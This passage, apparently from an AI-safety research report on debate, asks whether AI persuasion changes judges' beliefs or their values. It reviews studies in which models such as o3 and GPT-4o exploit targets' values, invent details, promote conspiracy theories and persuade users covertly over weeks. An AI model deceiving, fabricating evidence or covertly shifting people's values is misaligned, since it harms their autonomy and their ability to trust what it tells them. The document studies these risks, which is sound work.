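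Nearly 60% of the effect appeared to come from changes in people's beliefs about how likely they were to lose or gain money. How much they valued security and making their own decisions did not explain the effect. The warning about losing money had little effect on its own, probably because people already thought a loss was likely.

Jerit also tested replies to each claim. When critics warned that people could lose money, a direct reply that they could gain money left support at 0.42, almost unchanged. Pointing out that people could leave the money to their children raised support to 0.48. If a judge already believes the opponent's factual claim, a debater may therefore do better by raising a different consideration than by disputing the claim.

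Attempts to change how important a belief is to someone don't always succeed. Levine and Stephenson showed students at two Canadian universities and one American university statements about cutting government programs and about stem-cell research. In the Canadian sample, framing alone had no significant effect on opinions about welfare or on the importance of beliefs about it, and who made the statement mattered more than how it was framed.

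### Why mediation analysis is weak evidence of cause

Slothuus and Jerit both used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate change, called the mediator. In the simplest version, a researcher checks that the message changes the mediator, that the mediator predicts people's opinions, and that the message's effect on opinions shrinks when the mediator is held constant.

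Random assignment guarantees only the first of these steps. It makes the readers of the two welfare articles comparable, but Slothuus didn't randomly choose which students would think incentives were important. The students who thought so may have differed in other ways that affected their support for the bill. The opinion may even come before the belief. Jerit's respondents said whether they supported private accounts before they estimated their chances of losing or gaining money, and some may have picked an estimate that justified their answer.

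Having two mediators, beliefs and values, makes this harder because each can affect the other. Suppose a debater presents only evidence that the triage system prevents deaths, and the evidence also makes judges think of the decision as mainly about saving lives. They will then rate saving lives as more important and also raise their estimates of how many lives the system saves. An analysis that treats beliefs and values as separate routes would attribute some of the effect to a change in values, even though the debater made no argument about values.

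Imai and Yamamoto (2012), in *Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, illustrated the problem with an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which 261 people read an article about campaign finance reform. The main mediator was how important people thought free speech was, but the article could also have changed their beliefs about what the reform would do. Imai and Yamamoto (2013), in *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, reanalyzed three framing experiments, including this one and Slothuus's, and found that the original conclusions were "highly reliant" on the assumption that the mediators don't affect each other.

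Researchers could try to change the mediator directly in a randomly chosen group. But Keele, Tingley and colleagues warned in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention* that randomizing both the message and the mediator is not enough to show that the message works through the mediator. Suppose a story about a death leads 50 of 100 judges to give more weight to saving lives, but all 50 would have voted for the system anyway. In a second experiment, researchers manage to raise this weight in all 100 judges, and some of the other 50 change their votes. The story raises the weight on average, and raising the weight changes votes on average, yet the story changes no votes by raising the weight.

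### Persuading a bot whose values can't change

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by fixing the target's values in advance. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) does this in the first of three experiments on whether persuaders plan around what someone else knows and wants. The target chooses one of three proposals, each of which may raise, lower or not affect each of three attributes. In a scenario about AI policy, the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target may like, dislike or be indifferent to each attribute. The persuader knows all nine effects of the proposals on the attributes, but the target doesn't know four of them.

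In the game, the target starts out preferring one proposal but would prefer a second if it knew everything. The persuader wants it to choose the third. To win, the persuader must disclose two particular facts and hold back two others. If the target reasons correctly from fixed values, the persuader can win only by leaving facts out, and so by exploiting the target's existing values.

A persuader could occasionally win by luck. If it discloses *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

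(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of disclosing neither of the two harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance of disclosing both necessary facts, given that neither harmful fact is disclosed. The result is highest for six disclosures, at about 7.5%.

In the "revealed" version, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the "hidden" version, it had to ask or guess. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and they faced three kinds of target:

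- **A rational bot** always chose the best proposal according to its fixed values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and it believed whatever the persuader disclosed about the proposals' effects.
- **People playing a role** received values from the researchers and earned a bonus if they made the best choice according to those values.
- **People with their own values** first answered a survey that the researchers used to estimate what they wanted.

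The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, revealed | o3, hidden | People, revealed | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing a role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

o3 was much better than humans at persuading the bot when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. When this information was hidden, humans asked about it 6.1 times on average and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 times and disclosed 5.3 facts, often including ones that would help another proposal.

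With human targets, o3 did well even in the hidden games, although it hardly asked them anything. In the role-playing games, it asked 0.4 times on average and won about half. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed games. For debate, this suggests that describing the judge's values to a debater could make it much better at exploiting them, although newer models may be better at discovering those values themselves.

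The first experiment isolates the use of existing values because a persuader can change what the bot believes about the proposals but not what it values. When o3 told the bot that a proposal's effect on safety was a "10-unit swing," the exaggeration had no effect, because the bot's choice depended only on whether each attribute would rise, fall or stay the same.

In the third experiment, a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about. To see how often the disclosed facts alone could explain the results, Moore, Cooper and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen given the target's estimated values and the same disclosures. Human persuaders won 45% of these games but would have won 4% against the bot. The model won 66% but would have won 12% against the bot. The researchers concluded that persuaders were probably influencing how their targets weighed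 the attributes.

The role-playing games cast doubt on that conclusion. The targets were assigned values and had a financial reason to stick to them, yet persuaders still did better against them than they would have against the bot, by 34 percentage points for human persuaders and 49 for o3. When the targets used their own values, the differences were only slightly larger, at 41 and 54 points. So something other than a change in values probably explains most of the gap.

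Ties may be part of the explanation. When two proposals were equally good, the bot kept its earlier choice, while a person might go along with the persuader. In 20% of the role-playing games, the person and the bot would have made different choices that were equally good given what they knew. In another 19%, the person's choice was better than the bot's according to the assigned values and the full facts, and the bot's choice was never better than the person's.

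The model also invented details. In a game about ocean energy, it told a target that 2% of a project's revenue would fund the restoration of kelp beds and coral. The game specified only whether the health of marine ecosystems would rise, fall or stay the same. Someone who had always cared about the ocean might have believed this claim and chosen the proposal without any change in values. But the calculation for the bot left out such details, so this win would count as one that facts couldn't explain.

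Even the researchers' example of an attempt to change values could be read as an attempt to change a belief. They described o3 as trying to reframe a target's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. That argument is a claim about what safety controls do, and someone who accepts it may care about safety as much as before.

The third experiment also measured values roughly. Its survey classified each attribute as liked, disliked or neutral, so two liked attributes counted equally even if one mattered far more to the person. The researchers discarded 224 of 422 games because the target's first choice didn't match the estimated values, and another 52 because they were unfinished. Only 18 of the remaining games were revealed games with o3, so its 94% success rate means 17 wins. When the researchers included the mismatched games, o3 still outperformed human persuaders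 in the revealed games. But they didn't measure the targets' values again afterward, so the experiment can't show whether those values changed.

### A design for debate

An experiment could measure judges' beliefs and values before and after a debate, and assign arguments about facts separately from arguments about values. Before the debate, researchers would ask the triage judge how many deaths she thinks the system would prevent and how much longer patients with thin records would wait. To measure her values, they would give her the facts of several invented cases and ask her to choose. They might ask, for instance, how many deaths a plan would have to prevent to justify making poor patients wait another hour. They would repeat these questions on different days to see how much her answers normally vary.

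They would then randomly assign judges to one of four debates. The opponent would give the same speeches in each, but the debater in favor would offer a neutral summary, new evidence about lives saved, an argument for giving lives more weight than equality, or both the evidence and the argument. If each has only its intended effect, the formula predicts these results:

| What the debater adds | Estimate of lives saved | Weights of lives and equality | Score for the system |
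|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral summary | 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.06 |
| Evidence | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 | +0.06 |
| Value argument | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | +0.05 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.3 | +0.20 |

The evidence alone raises the score by 0.12 and the value argument alone by 0.11. Together they raise it by 0.26, which is 0.03 more than the sum, because the added weight on saving lives (0.1) is multiplied by the increase in the estimate (0.3). Researchers therefore can't conclude that the evidence changed anyone's values just because the two arguments reinforce each other.

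The arguments may also have unintended effects. A value argument focused on deaths in waiting rooms could make judges think such deaths are more common, so researchers need to measure beliefs and weights in all four groups afterward. They could also ask each judge how she would vote if the system saved only as many lives as she first thought. A judge who changed only her estimate should go back to rejecting the system, while one who changed her weights should still accept it.

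The most informative measure would be a transfer test, where the judge decides a new case that involves the same values but different facts. Suppose a city is considering a rule that always sends the nearest ambulance. Most ambulances are in the center, so the rule would save lives overall but make people in poor outer districts wait longer. Given these facts, the judge scores the rule at +0.5 for saving lives, −0.6 for equal treatment, and 0 for families' say. Under her original weights, the total is −0.04 and she rejects the rule. Evidence about AI triage has no bearing on ambulances, so if that is all she learned from the debate, she should still reject it. If she now gives more weight to saving lives, the total is +0.07 and she should accept it.

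A second new case would help detect a change in what "equal treatment" means to her. Suppose a hospital wants to let senior doctors move patients up the queue whenever they see fit. Like the ambulance plan, this would save lives and make poor patients wait longer, but it wouldn't apply a common rule to everyone. A judge who has come to think that equality is partly about common rules would judge the ambulance plan less harshly than before, but she wouldn't soften her judgment of the hospital plan.

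| What the debate changed | Ambulance rule | Doctors' discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Only her beliefs about AI triage | −0.04, reject | −0.04, reject |
| Her weights | +0.07, accept | +0.07, accept |
| Her idea of equal treatment | +0.12, accept | −0.04, reject |

The third row uses the same redefinition as before, which raises her rating of equal treatment from −0.6 to −0.2 when a common rule applies.

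Researchers would repeat the measurements after a two-week delay and a reminder, as in the test for salience. They should use different cases with the same structure, since the judge may remember her earlier answers. If the debate only drew her attention to deaths, she might accept the ambulance rule on the day of the debate but reject a similar plan later. If her values changed, she should accept both. A belief about triage may last or fade depending on how well she remembers the evidence, but it should not affect her decision about ambulances in either case.

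Scripted speeches make it clear which argument each judge heard, but they may be weaker than what a trained debater would produce. A second experiment could let AI debaters write their own speeches, with some debaters restricted to factual arguments. The researchers would have to check the speeches, because a debater told to stick to facts can still choose facts for their emotional effect.

### What could still mislead the researchers

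A judge may not accept the facts researchers give her about a new case. After hearing about deaths in waiting rooms, she might assume that the ambulance rule would save more lives than they told her. If she raises her estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, her score becomes +0.04 under her original weights, and she accepts the rule even though her values haven't changed. Researchers should therefore ask both whether she supports each plan and what she expects it to do.

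She may also guess what the experiment is about and give the answer she thinks the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Or she may support the ambulance rule to seem consistent with her vote on triage. Slothuus told his students that he was studying how clearly newspapers communicate. Debate researchers could similarly have a different team present the new cases, mixed with unrelated ones, as a separate study, and explain the connection afterward.

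Ratings have a further problem, because people can change how they use a scale. Suppose the judge rates the importance of equality at 8 out of 10 before the debate. After hearing about the father's death, she decides to reserve high numbers for matters of life and death, and gives equality a 6. She might still make the same trade-offs between lives and equality as before.

Choices avoid this problem but reveal less, since each shows only whether she accepts a plan. Researchers could find where she switches by offering her a series of ambulance plans that save different numbers of lives. If the rating for equal treatment stays at −0.6, she would accept a plan under her original weights once its rating for saving lives passes 0.6. With weights of 0.5 for saving lives and 0.3 for equal treatment, she would accept it once that rating passes 0.36. Researchers could detect this difference even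 if she used the rating scale differently after the debate.

These questions could influence the judge. Moore, Goodman and colleagues warned that repeatedly asking people for their opinion can change their behavior and may encourage them to give stable answers. A judge who has just stated how she weighs lives against equality may resist an argument that would otherwise have persuaded her. Researchers could check for this by skipping the initial questions for a randomly chosen half of the judges in each group. If those judges end up with different weights from the rest, the questions have affected the result.

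## Have conversations with AI changed people's values, or only their beliefs?

Conversations with AI models have changed many people's opinions, and seem to have done so mainly by supplying information. There is much less evidence that they have changed anyone's values. Most of the large experiments recorded only opinions, so we have to infer how the persuasion worked from which methods worked best.

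### Facts did better than appeals to values

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a particular stance, and people rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100. The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight strategies. One was only to be as persuasive as possible, and others included concentrating on facts and evidence, telling stories, and using moral reframing.

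The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, although human persuaders have sometimes had success with it. The number of checkable claims may explain these differences. One of the most persuasive models made more than 25 per conversation with the information prompt, but fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. A model that uses its messages to discuss a person's values has less room for facts, so we don't know how well moral reframing would do if it included as much information.

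Moral reframing and factual argument also both use values that people already hold. The comparison suggests which works better for current models, but it can't show how hard it would be to change the values themselves.

The researchers also tested a method similar to the reward in debate training. They trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, then had the persuader generate at least 12 candidate replies and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. With openly available models, this made the conversations 2.32 points more persuasive, but it also added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

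A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations in which AI models, ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters tried to persuade 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare and were offered bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

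The models' advantage seems to have come from speed and length. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI model to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI that beat them. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who said they relied mainly on facts, though the persuaders chose their own approaches.

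These results are consistent with a change in beliefs, but they don't prove that values stayed the same. Thirty true facts about missed heart attacks could raise the triage judge's estimate of the lives saved, but they could also make her stop thinking about equal treatment.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Adults' values usually change slowly, so if the conversations had given people new values, we might expect more of the effect to last. Forgetting facts would be a simpler explanation for the decline, although people can forget arguments about values too.

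### False claims worked about as well as true ones

An AI that persuades by making many claims may not need those claims to be true. In the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the partner's share of inaccurate claims.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this more directly with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior, and then talked with an AI model that argued for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and people rated their belief from 0 to 100.

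| Model | Rise in belief after arguments for the theory | Fall in belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them, even though around nine in ten of the theories were false. Debunking more often produced very large changes, however. Instructing the model to be accurate cut its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations the model no longer argued for the theory, and often argued against it instead.

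Even with that instruction, the model convinced some people by using true statements misleadingly. It could choose suggestive facts, leave out context or put two facts together so that they implied something false. A debater does much the same thing by listing the five hospitals where deaths fell and omitting the three where they didn't. Instructing a debater to be accurate would prevent invented trials more reliably than selective lists.

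A fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all substantially raised belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

These results all concern factual beliefs. Someone can come to believe that the government is spraying chemicals and still care about honesty and health as much as before. For debate, the results are therefore evidence about exploiting a judge's existing values.

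Nobody argued with the AI during these conversations, so the results don't refute the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Afterward, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and the AI rebutted its own false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. An opponent in a debate could rebut the same claims, but the judge would have no confession from the other side to help her decide whom to trust.

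### Five minutes with a moral chatbot

The strongest claim that AI has changed people's values comes from a small study at the University of Hong Kong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral eight short scenarios were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

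After rating each scenario, people talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change their rating without telling them. It argued for leniency if they had rated the scenario above 5, for strictness if they had rated it below 5, and in a random direction if they had rated it exactly 5. For the other four, a chatbot discussed something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. People then rated the scenario again, and once more about two weeks later.

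| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot urged strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot urged leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who had ratings in all three rows. In a separate analysis of the 47 people who completed the follow-up, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the chatbot urged leniency, and then to 6.81 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues described the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the new ratings held.

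One problem is that the starting rating determined which way the chatbot argued. Suppose someone would rate the manager's behavior 6 on average, but gives it anything from 4 to 8 on a particular day. If she starts at 8, the chatbot argues for leniency, and her next rating will probably be lower even if she ignores it. If she starts at 4, it argues for strictness, and her next rating will probably be higher. This is regression to the mean, and in both cases it moves her rating in the direction the chatbot argued for. The neutral conversations don't rule it out by themselves, because their average combines high starting ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise, and these changes cancel out.

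Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the scenarios with neutral conversations that people had first rated above 5 from those first rated below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had changed only for scenarios the chatbot had discussed. This is good evidence that the chatbot had an effect, at least at first.

The check is less convincing about the two weeks that followed. The high ratings that the chatbot had left alone also fell, which the researchers attributed to regression to the mean, while those it had already lowered stayed about the same. The low ratings showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the two conditions was not significant. The researchers concluded that the persuasion had lasted, but they compared the first rating with the second and the second with the third. To measure how much of the two-week change the chatbot caused, they would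 need to compare the first rating with the third in both conditions. Because the untouched high ratings fell toward the lowered ones, the chatbot's lasting effect on leniency may be smaller than the table suggests.

### A new verdict is not always a new value

Even if the whole effect is real and lasting, people may have changed their ratings without changing their values. The scenarios were one sentence long, so people had to imagine most of the facts. When the chatbot argued for leniency, it was instructed to raise considerations such as the person's motives, the pressure they were under, what they didn't know and whether the harm could be undone. When it argued for strictness, it raised foreseeable harm, the duties of a role and alternatives the person had neglected.

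Many of these are questions of fact. A participant who comes to think that the owner pressured the manager may judge the promotion less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. In the triage formula, only *b* would change. Other participants may have decided that good motives excuse more than they used to think, which would be closer to a change in values but would produce the same ratings.

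The researchers emphasized that the same people became stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others. This helps show that the chatbot caused the changes, and it also makes a general change in values less likely. Someone who had come to care less about fairness should have become more lenient about both the manager and the teammate who passes only to his friends, even if the chatbot had discussed only one of them. But the average rating of the undiscussed scenarios barely changed. This is only a weak test, because the scenarios involved different values and the chatbot had pushed people toward both stricter and more lenient ratings.

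People also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, but these ratings didn't consistently change along with the immorality ratings. Right after the conversations, they had shifted modestly in the chatbot's direction overall, but two weeks later they didn't differ significantly from those in the neutral condition. When the researchers analyzed the two directions separately, punishment ratings didn't change significantly after arguments for leniency, and they increased after arguments for strictness only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues suggested that the chatbot's instructions targeted immorality and that punishment is a distinct kind of judgment. Both points are reasonable, since someone can think an act is worse without wanting a harsher penalty. But a deep change in what people cared about would probably have affected both ratings.

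The study also can't show that the chatbot's arguments changed people's ratings, because five minutes spent thinking about the manager might have the same effect. The neutral conversations were about cats and dogs, so they gave people no chance to reconsider the manager. People rated both chatbots as equally likable and convincing, and the researchers concluded from this that people hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. But the researchers didn't report asking people whether either chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

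### Measuring values directly

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, pointed out that Teng and colleagues had measured people's verdicts, not how they prioritized different values. To measure these priorities, Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas and then complete a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as achievement, security and care for others. Everyone did both tasks three times, with different dilemmas.

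Some participants first discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think, without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations written by AI models. People who had talked with a model gave more priority to personal interests, and less to their relations with others, than people who had read the list. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mostly from values concerned with success and status. The shift had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

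This is better evidence about values than a change in moral ratings, since the questionnaire measures people's general priorities. But the shift faded so quickly that the conversations probably affected how salient these values were more than how much weight people would give them on reflection. Rahman and colleagues likewise described it as a change in the values active during a judgment, which they distinguished from a person's enduring priorities.

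The models in this experiment weren't trying to persuade anyone. A debater that was might produce a larger or longer-lasting shift, though an opponent might reverse it. Even a neutral assistant that helps a judge think through a debate could briefly shift her priorities.

### What happens in real conversations

Experiments show what AI can do when researchers set up the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for signs of changed values in ordinary use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025.

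They used the term "value judgment distortion" for cases where an AI moves people's judgments of right and wrong, or of what matters, away from their authentic values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If the AI convinces her that the forest is only scrubland, it has distorted her beliefs. If she still knows the forest is ecologically important but unknowingly gives in to pressure to put economic needs first, it has distorted her value judgment. The first case is close to misleading a judge about facts, and the second is close to changing how much weight she gives to different values.

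The researchers usually couldn't observe people's authentic values, so they looked for situations in which distortion could occur. They rated each conversation's potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, depending on how far the user handed moral judgments over to the AI. A conversation would count as mild if the user asked once whether it was rude to stop replying to someone after three dates and got a firm yes. It would count as severe if the user said she trusted the AI's judgment over her own and consulted it on her divorce, her children and her career.

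Their scheme also allows for moral learning. Suppose a user asks what a good person should do for a friend in an abusive relationship. The AI asks what worries her and what matters most to her, and she works out her own answer. The researchers would rate this as having no potential for distortion, even if her view changed. The distinction depends on who does the reasoning, so the same new view could count as learning in one conversation and as a warning sign in another.

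The scheme generally doesn't count cases where an AI agrees with moral judgments the user has already expressed. This makes sense if the aim is to find where the AI's values could replace the user's. But conversations that inflate an existing value or harden a prejudice could then go uncounted.

Severe potential for value judgment distortion appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. The researchers also studied 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 0.5% of their sample. Most of these users asked the AI for a moral verdict, often on a partner or relative, and few argued with the answer. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Training on this approval could reward the AI for influencing people's value judgments, as could training on the verdicts of debate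 judges.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's values had clearly been distorted, but they found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They could detect distorted values only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might feel neither. They also had no confirmed example of distorted values with which to test their classifier. They warned against treating the lack of clear cases as evidence that such changes don't happen.

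### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

People who ask an AI for moral verdicts have chosen the subject themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI has to wait for a chance to raise a subject. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

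For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against the first group's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

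The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations with the stealth group, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to steer people toward economic topics. This lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people whom the chatbot reached with an argument. The remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open argument.

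Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the effect of the open argument as soon as it ended, while most of the hints were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099. (The researchers cautioned that this group selected itself, so the comparison doesn't establish a cause.)

People in the open-argument group rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on whether it was trying to persuade them than the control group, who had chatted with it about autumn, but it still changed their opinions. The stealth group's ratings were only slightly higher than the control group's. Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you is therefore limited protection, and judges in a debate also know that the debaters are trying to persuade them.

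### Which of these is a debate judge more like?

A debate judge is much more like the people who had the open conversation. She can't steer the discussion back to her holiday plans, because her job is to read arguments about one question. She reads full speeches and gives her verdict right afterward. The stealth effect was small because these conditions were absent, so it provides little reassurance about debate.

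But the people in the open conversation heard only one side, which is closer to consultancy than to debate, where the judge reads a reply to every argument. In Chong and Druckman's framing experiments, strong appeals on opposite sides tended to cancel out, and two AI debaters can produce facts equally fast. The average shift in a debate may therefore be well below 0.36 standard deviations. It could be larger if one side has better material, or if training has made the debaters more persuasive than the chatbot, which worked from written instructions alone.

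We also can't tell from the experiment how much of that 0.36 came from changes in values. Velez and colleagues averaged three questions, two about basic income and one about whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. The last question comes closer to measuring a value, but someone could change their answer to any of the three after learning what such a policy would cost. A strict word limit on speeches might weaken persuasion that relies on making many claims, as it did for the AI that matched the debaters. It might do less against an argument about what matters, because such an argument can fit in a sentence.

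A judge may also read debates every week for months. The field experiment tested repeated hints, and the other studies tested one or a few open conversations, so none of them shows how repeated open argument affects a person's values. Even a shift as brief as the one Rahman and colleagues measured could matter in each debate, because the judge picks the winner before the shift fades.

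## Which changes of value would a judge endorse on reflection?

Suppose a debate leaves the triage judge caring less about equal treatment, and the change lasts. Two weeks later, a researcher shows her everything the debaters did and asks whether she is glad of the change. She says she is, because she used to fuss about waiting times and now sees what matters. But she is evaluating the change by the priorities it gave her. She might have been just as glad if the debate had made her care more about equal treatment.

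This circularity is a problem for any test that relies on a judge's approval. Philosophers have tried to avoid it by asking at a better time, imagining a better-informed judge, or examining how the change came about.

### Before, after or from an ideal standpoint

Asking the judge before the debate whether she would approve of a change in her values avoids circularity, because the debaters have not yet influenced those values. But a judge who gives priority to people who pay the most tax would refuse a debate that might convince her that poor patients matter as much as rich ones, and her refusal is not evidence that being convinced would harm her.

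People can also approve a bad change too easily beforehand. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. He might accept, and he would then mind the next pill a little less. Similarly, a judge might agree each week to take 0.01 off the weight she gives to equal treatment. After thirty weeks the weight would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, a change she would have refused at the start.

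Asking the judge afterwards has the opposite weakness. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, studied the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it." The inference often looks sound, as when Harman decided to work on a paper instead of going to a movie. But she also imagined a drug that would warp her perceptions, so that she would make terrible choices and be happy about them and about having taken the drug. That future happiness would give her no reason to take it.

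In that case the later attitude is unreasonable, but Harman found the same problem in cases where it is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old who has a child will love him and be glad that he exists, but it doesn't follow that she should conceive at that age. People in such cases can often expect to be glad whichever option they choose, so that expectation can't show which one they should choose.

Harman suggested that a principle she called Reflection for Desires might seem to justify this kind of reasoning. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be in no worse "epistemic or evaluative position" when you have it, you should have that preference now. Whether the principle applies to a debate judge depends almost entirely on the second condition, but we were already trying to find out whether the debate left her in a worse position to evaluate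 things.

A version of this problem arises in law when the goal is to make people better off by their own standards. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this criterion gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

A compromise would be to average the judge's earlier and later scores, much as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If the debate moves the judge's weights to 0.5 for lives, 0.3 for equality and 0.2 for families' say, the triage system scores −0.06 by her old values and +0.05 by her new ones. With equal weight on each, the average is −0.005, so she should narrowly reject it. But she should accept it if her later values count for more than about 55%, so someone still has to decide how much weight each set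 of values gets.

We could instead ask which changes the judge would approve of if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist may regard this change as brainwashing before reading the novel, but would regard it as an insight afterwards. Being fully informed seems to require reading the novel. If so, the fully informed version of this altruist is an egoist, and it is hard to say whether that version has learned something or lost something.

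### Does she want the value to move her?

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug but wants not to act on it, so when he takes the drug he acts against his own will. Another has the same craving and is content to act on it. On this view, a judge's new concern for saving lives is her own if she wants it to guide her decisions.

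This would rule out some changes that debates cause. If a judge notices that disgust at sick people has begun to influence her votes, and she wishes it didn't, she can disown it. But a debater can also change what she wishes. In the driving charge example, the debater belittled the judge's worry about poor drivers, which gave her a reason to want to be rid of it. Once she wants that, losing the worry will feel to her like self-control.

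Frankfurt's approach offers no protection here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on strict versions of the approach, it doesn't matter where a person's higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are rational and well informed.

Philosophers often test such views with a pair of psychological twins, which Weimer (2009) describes in *Beyond History*. The twins' minds are exactly alike, but one twin's values developed in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Since the twins want the same things and feel the same way about wanting them, both must get the same result on Frankfurt's test. Weimer thinks only their histories can distinguish them.

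### Would she have resisted?

John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy in 1991, and Mele (1993) quotes its three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets all three. First, she didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

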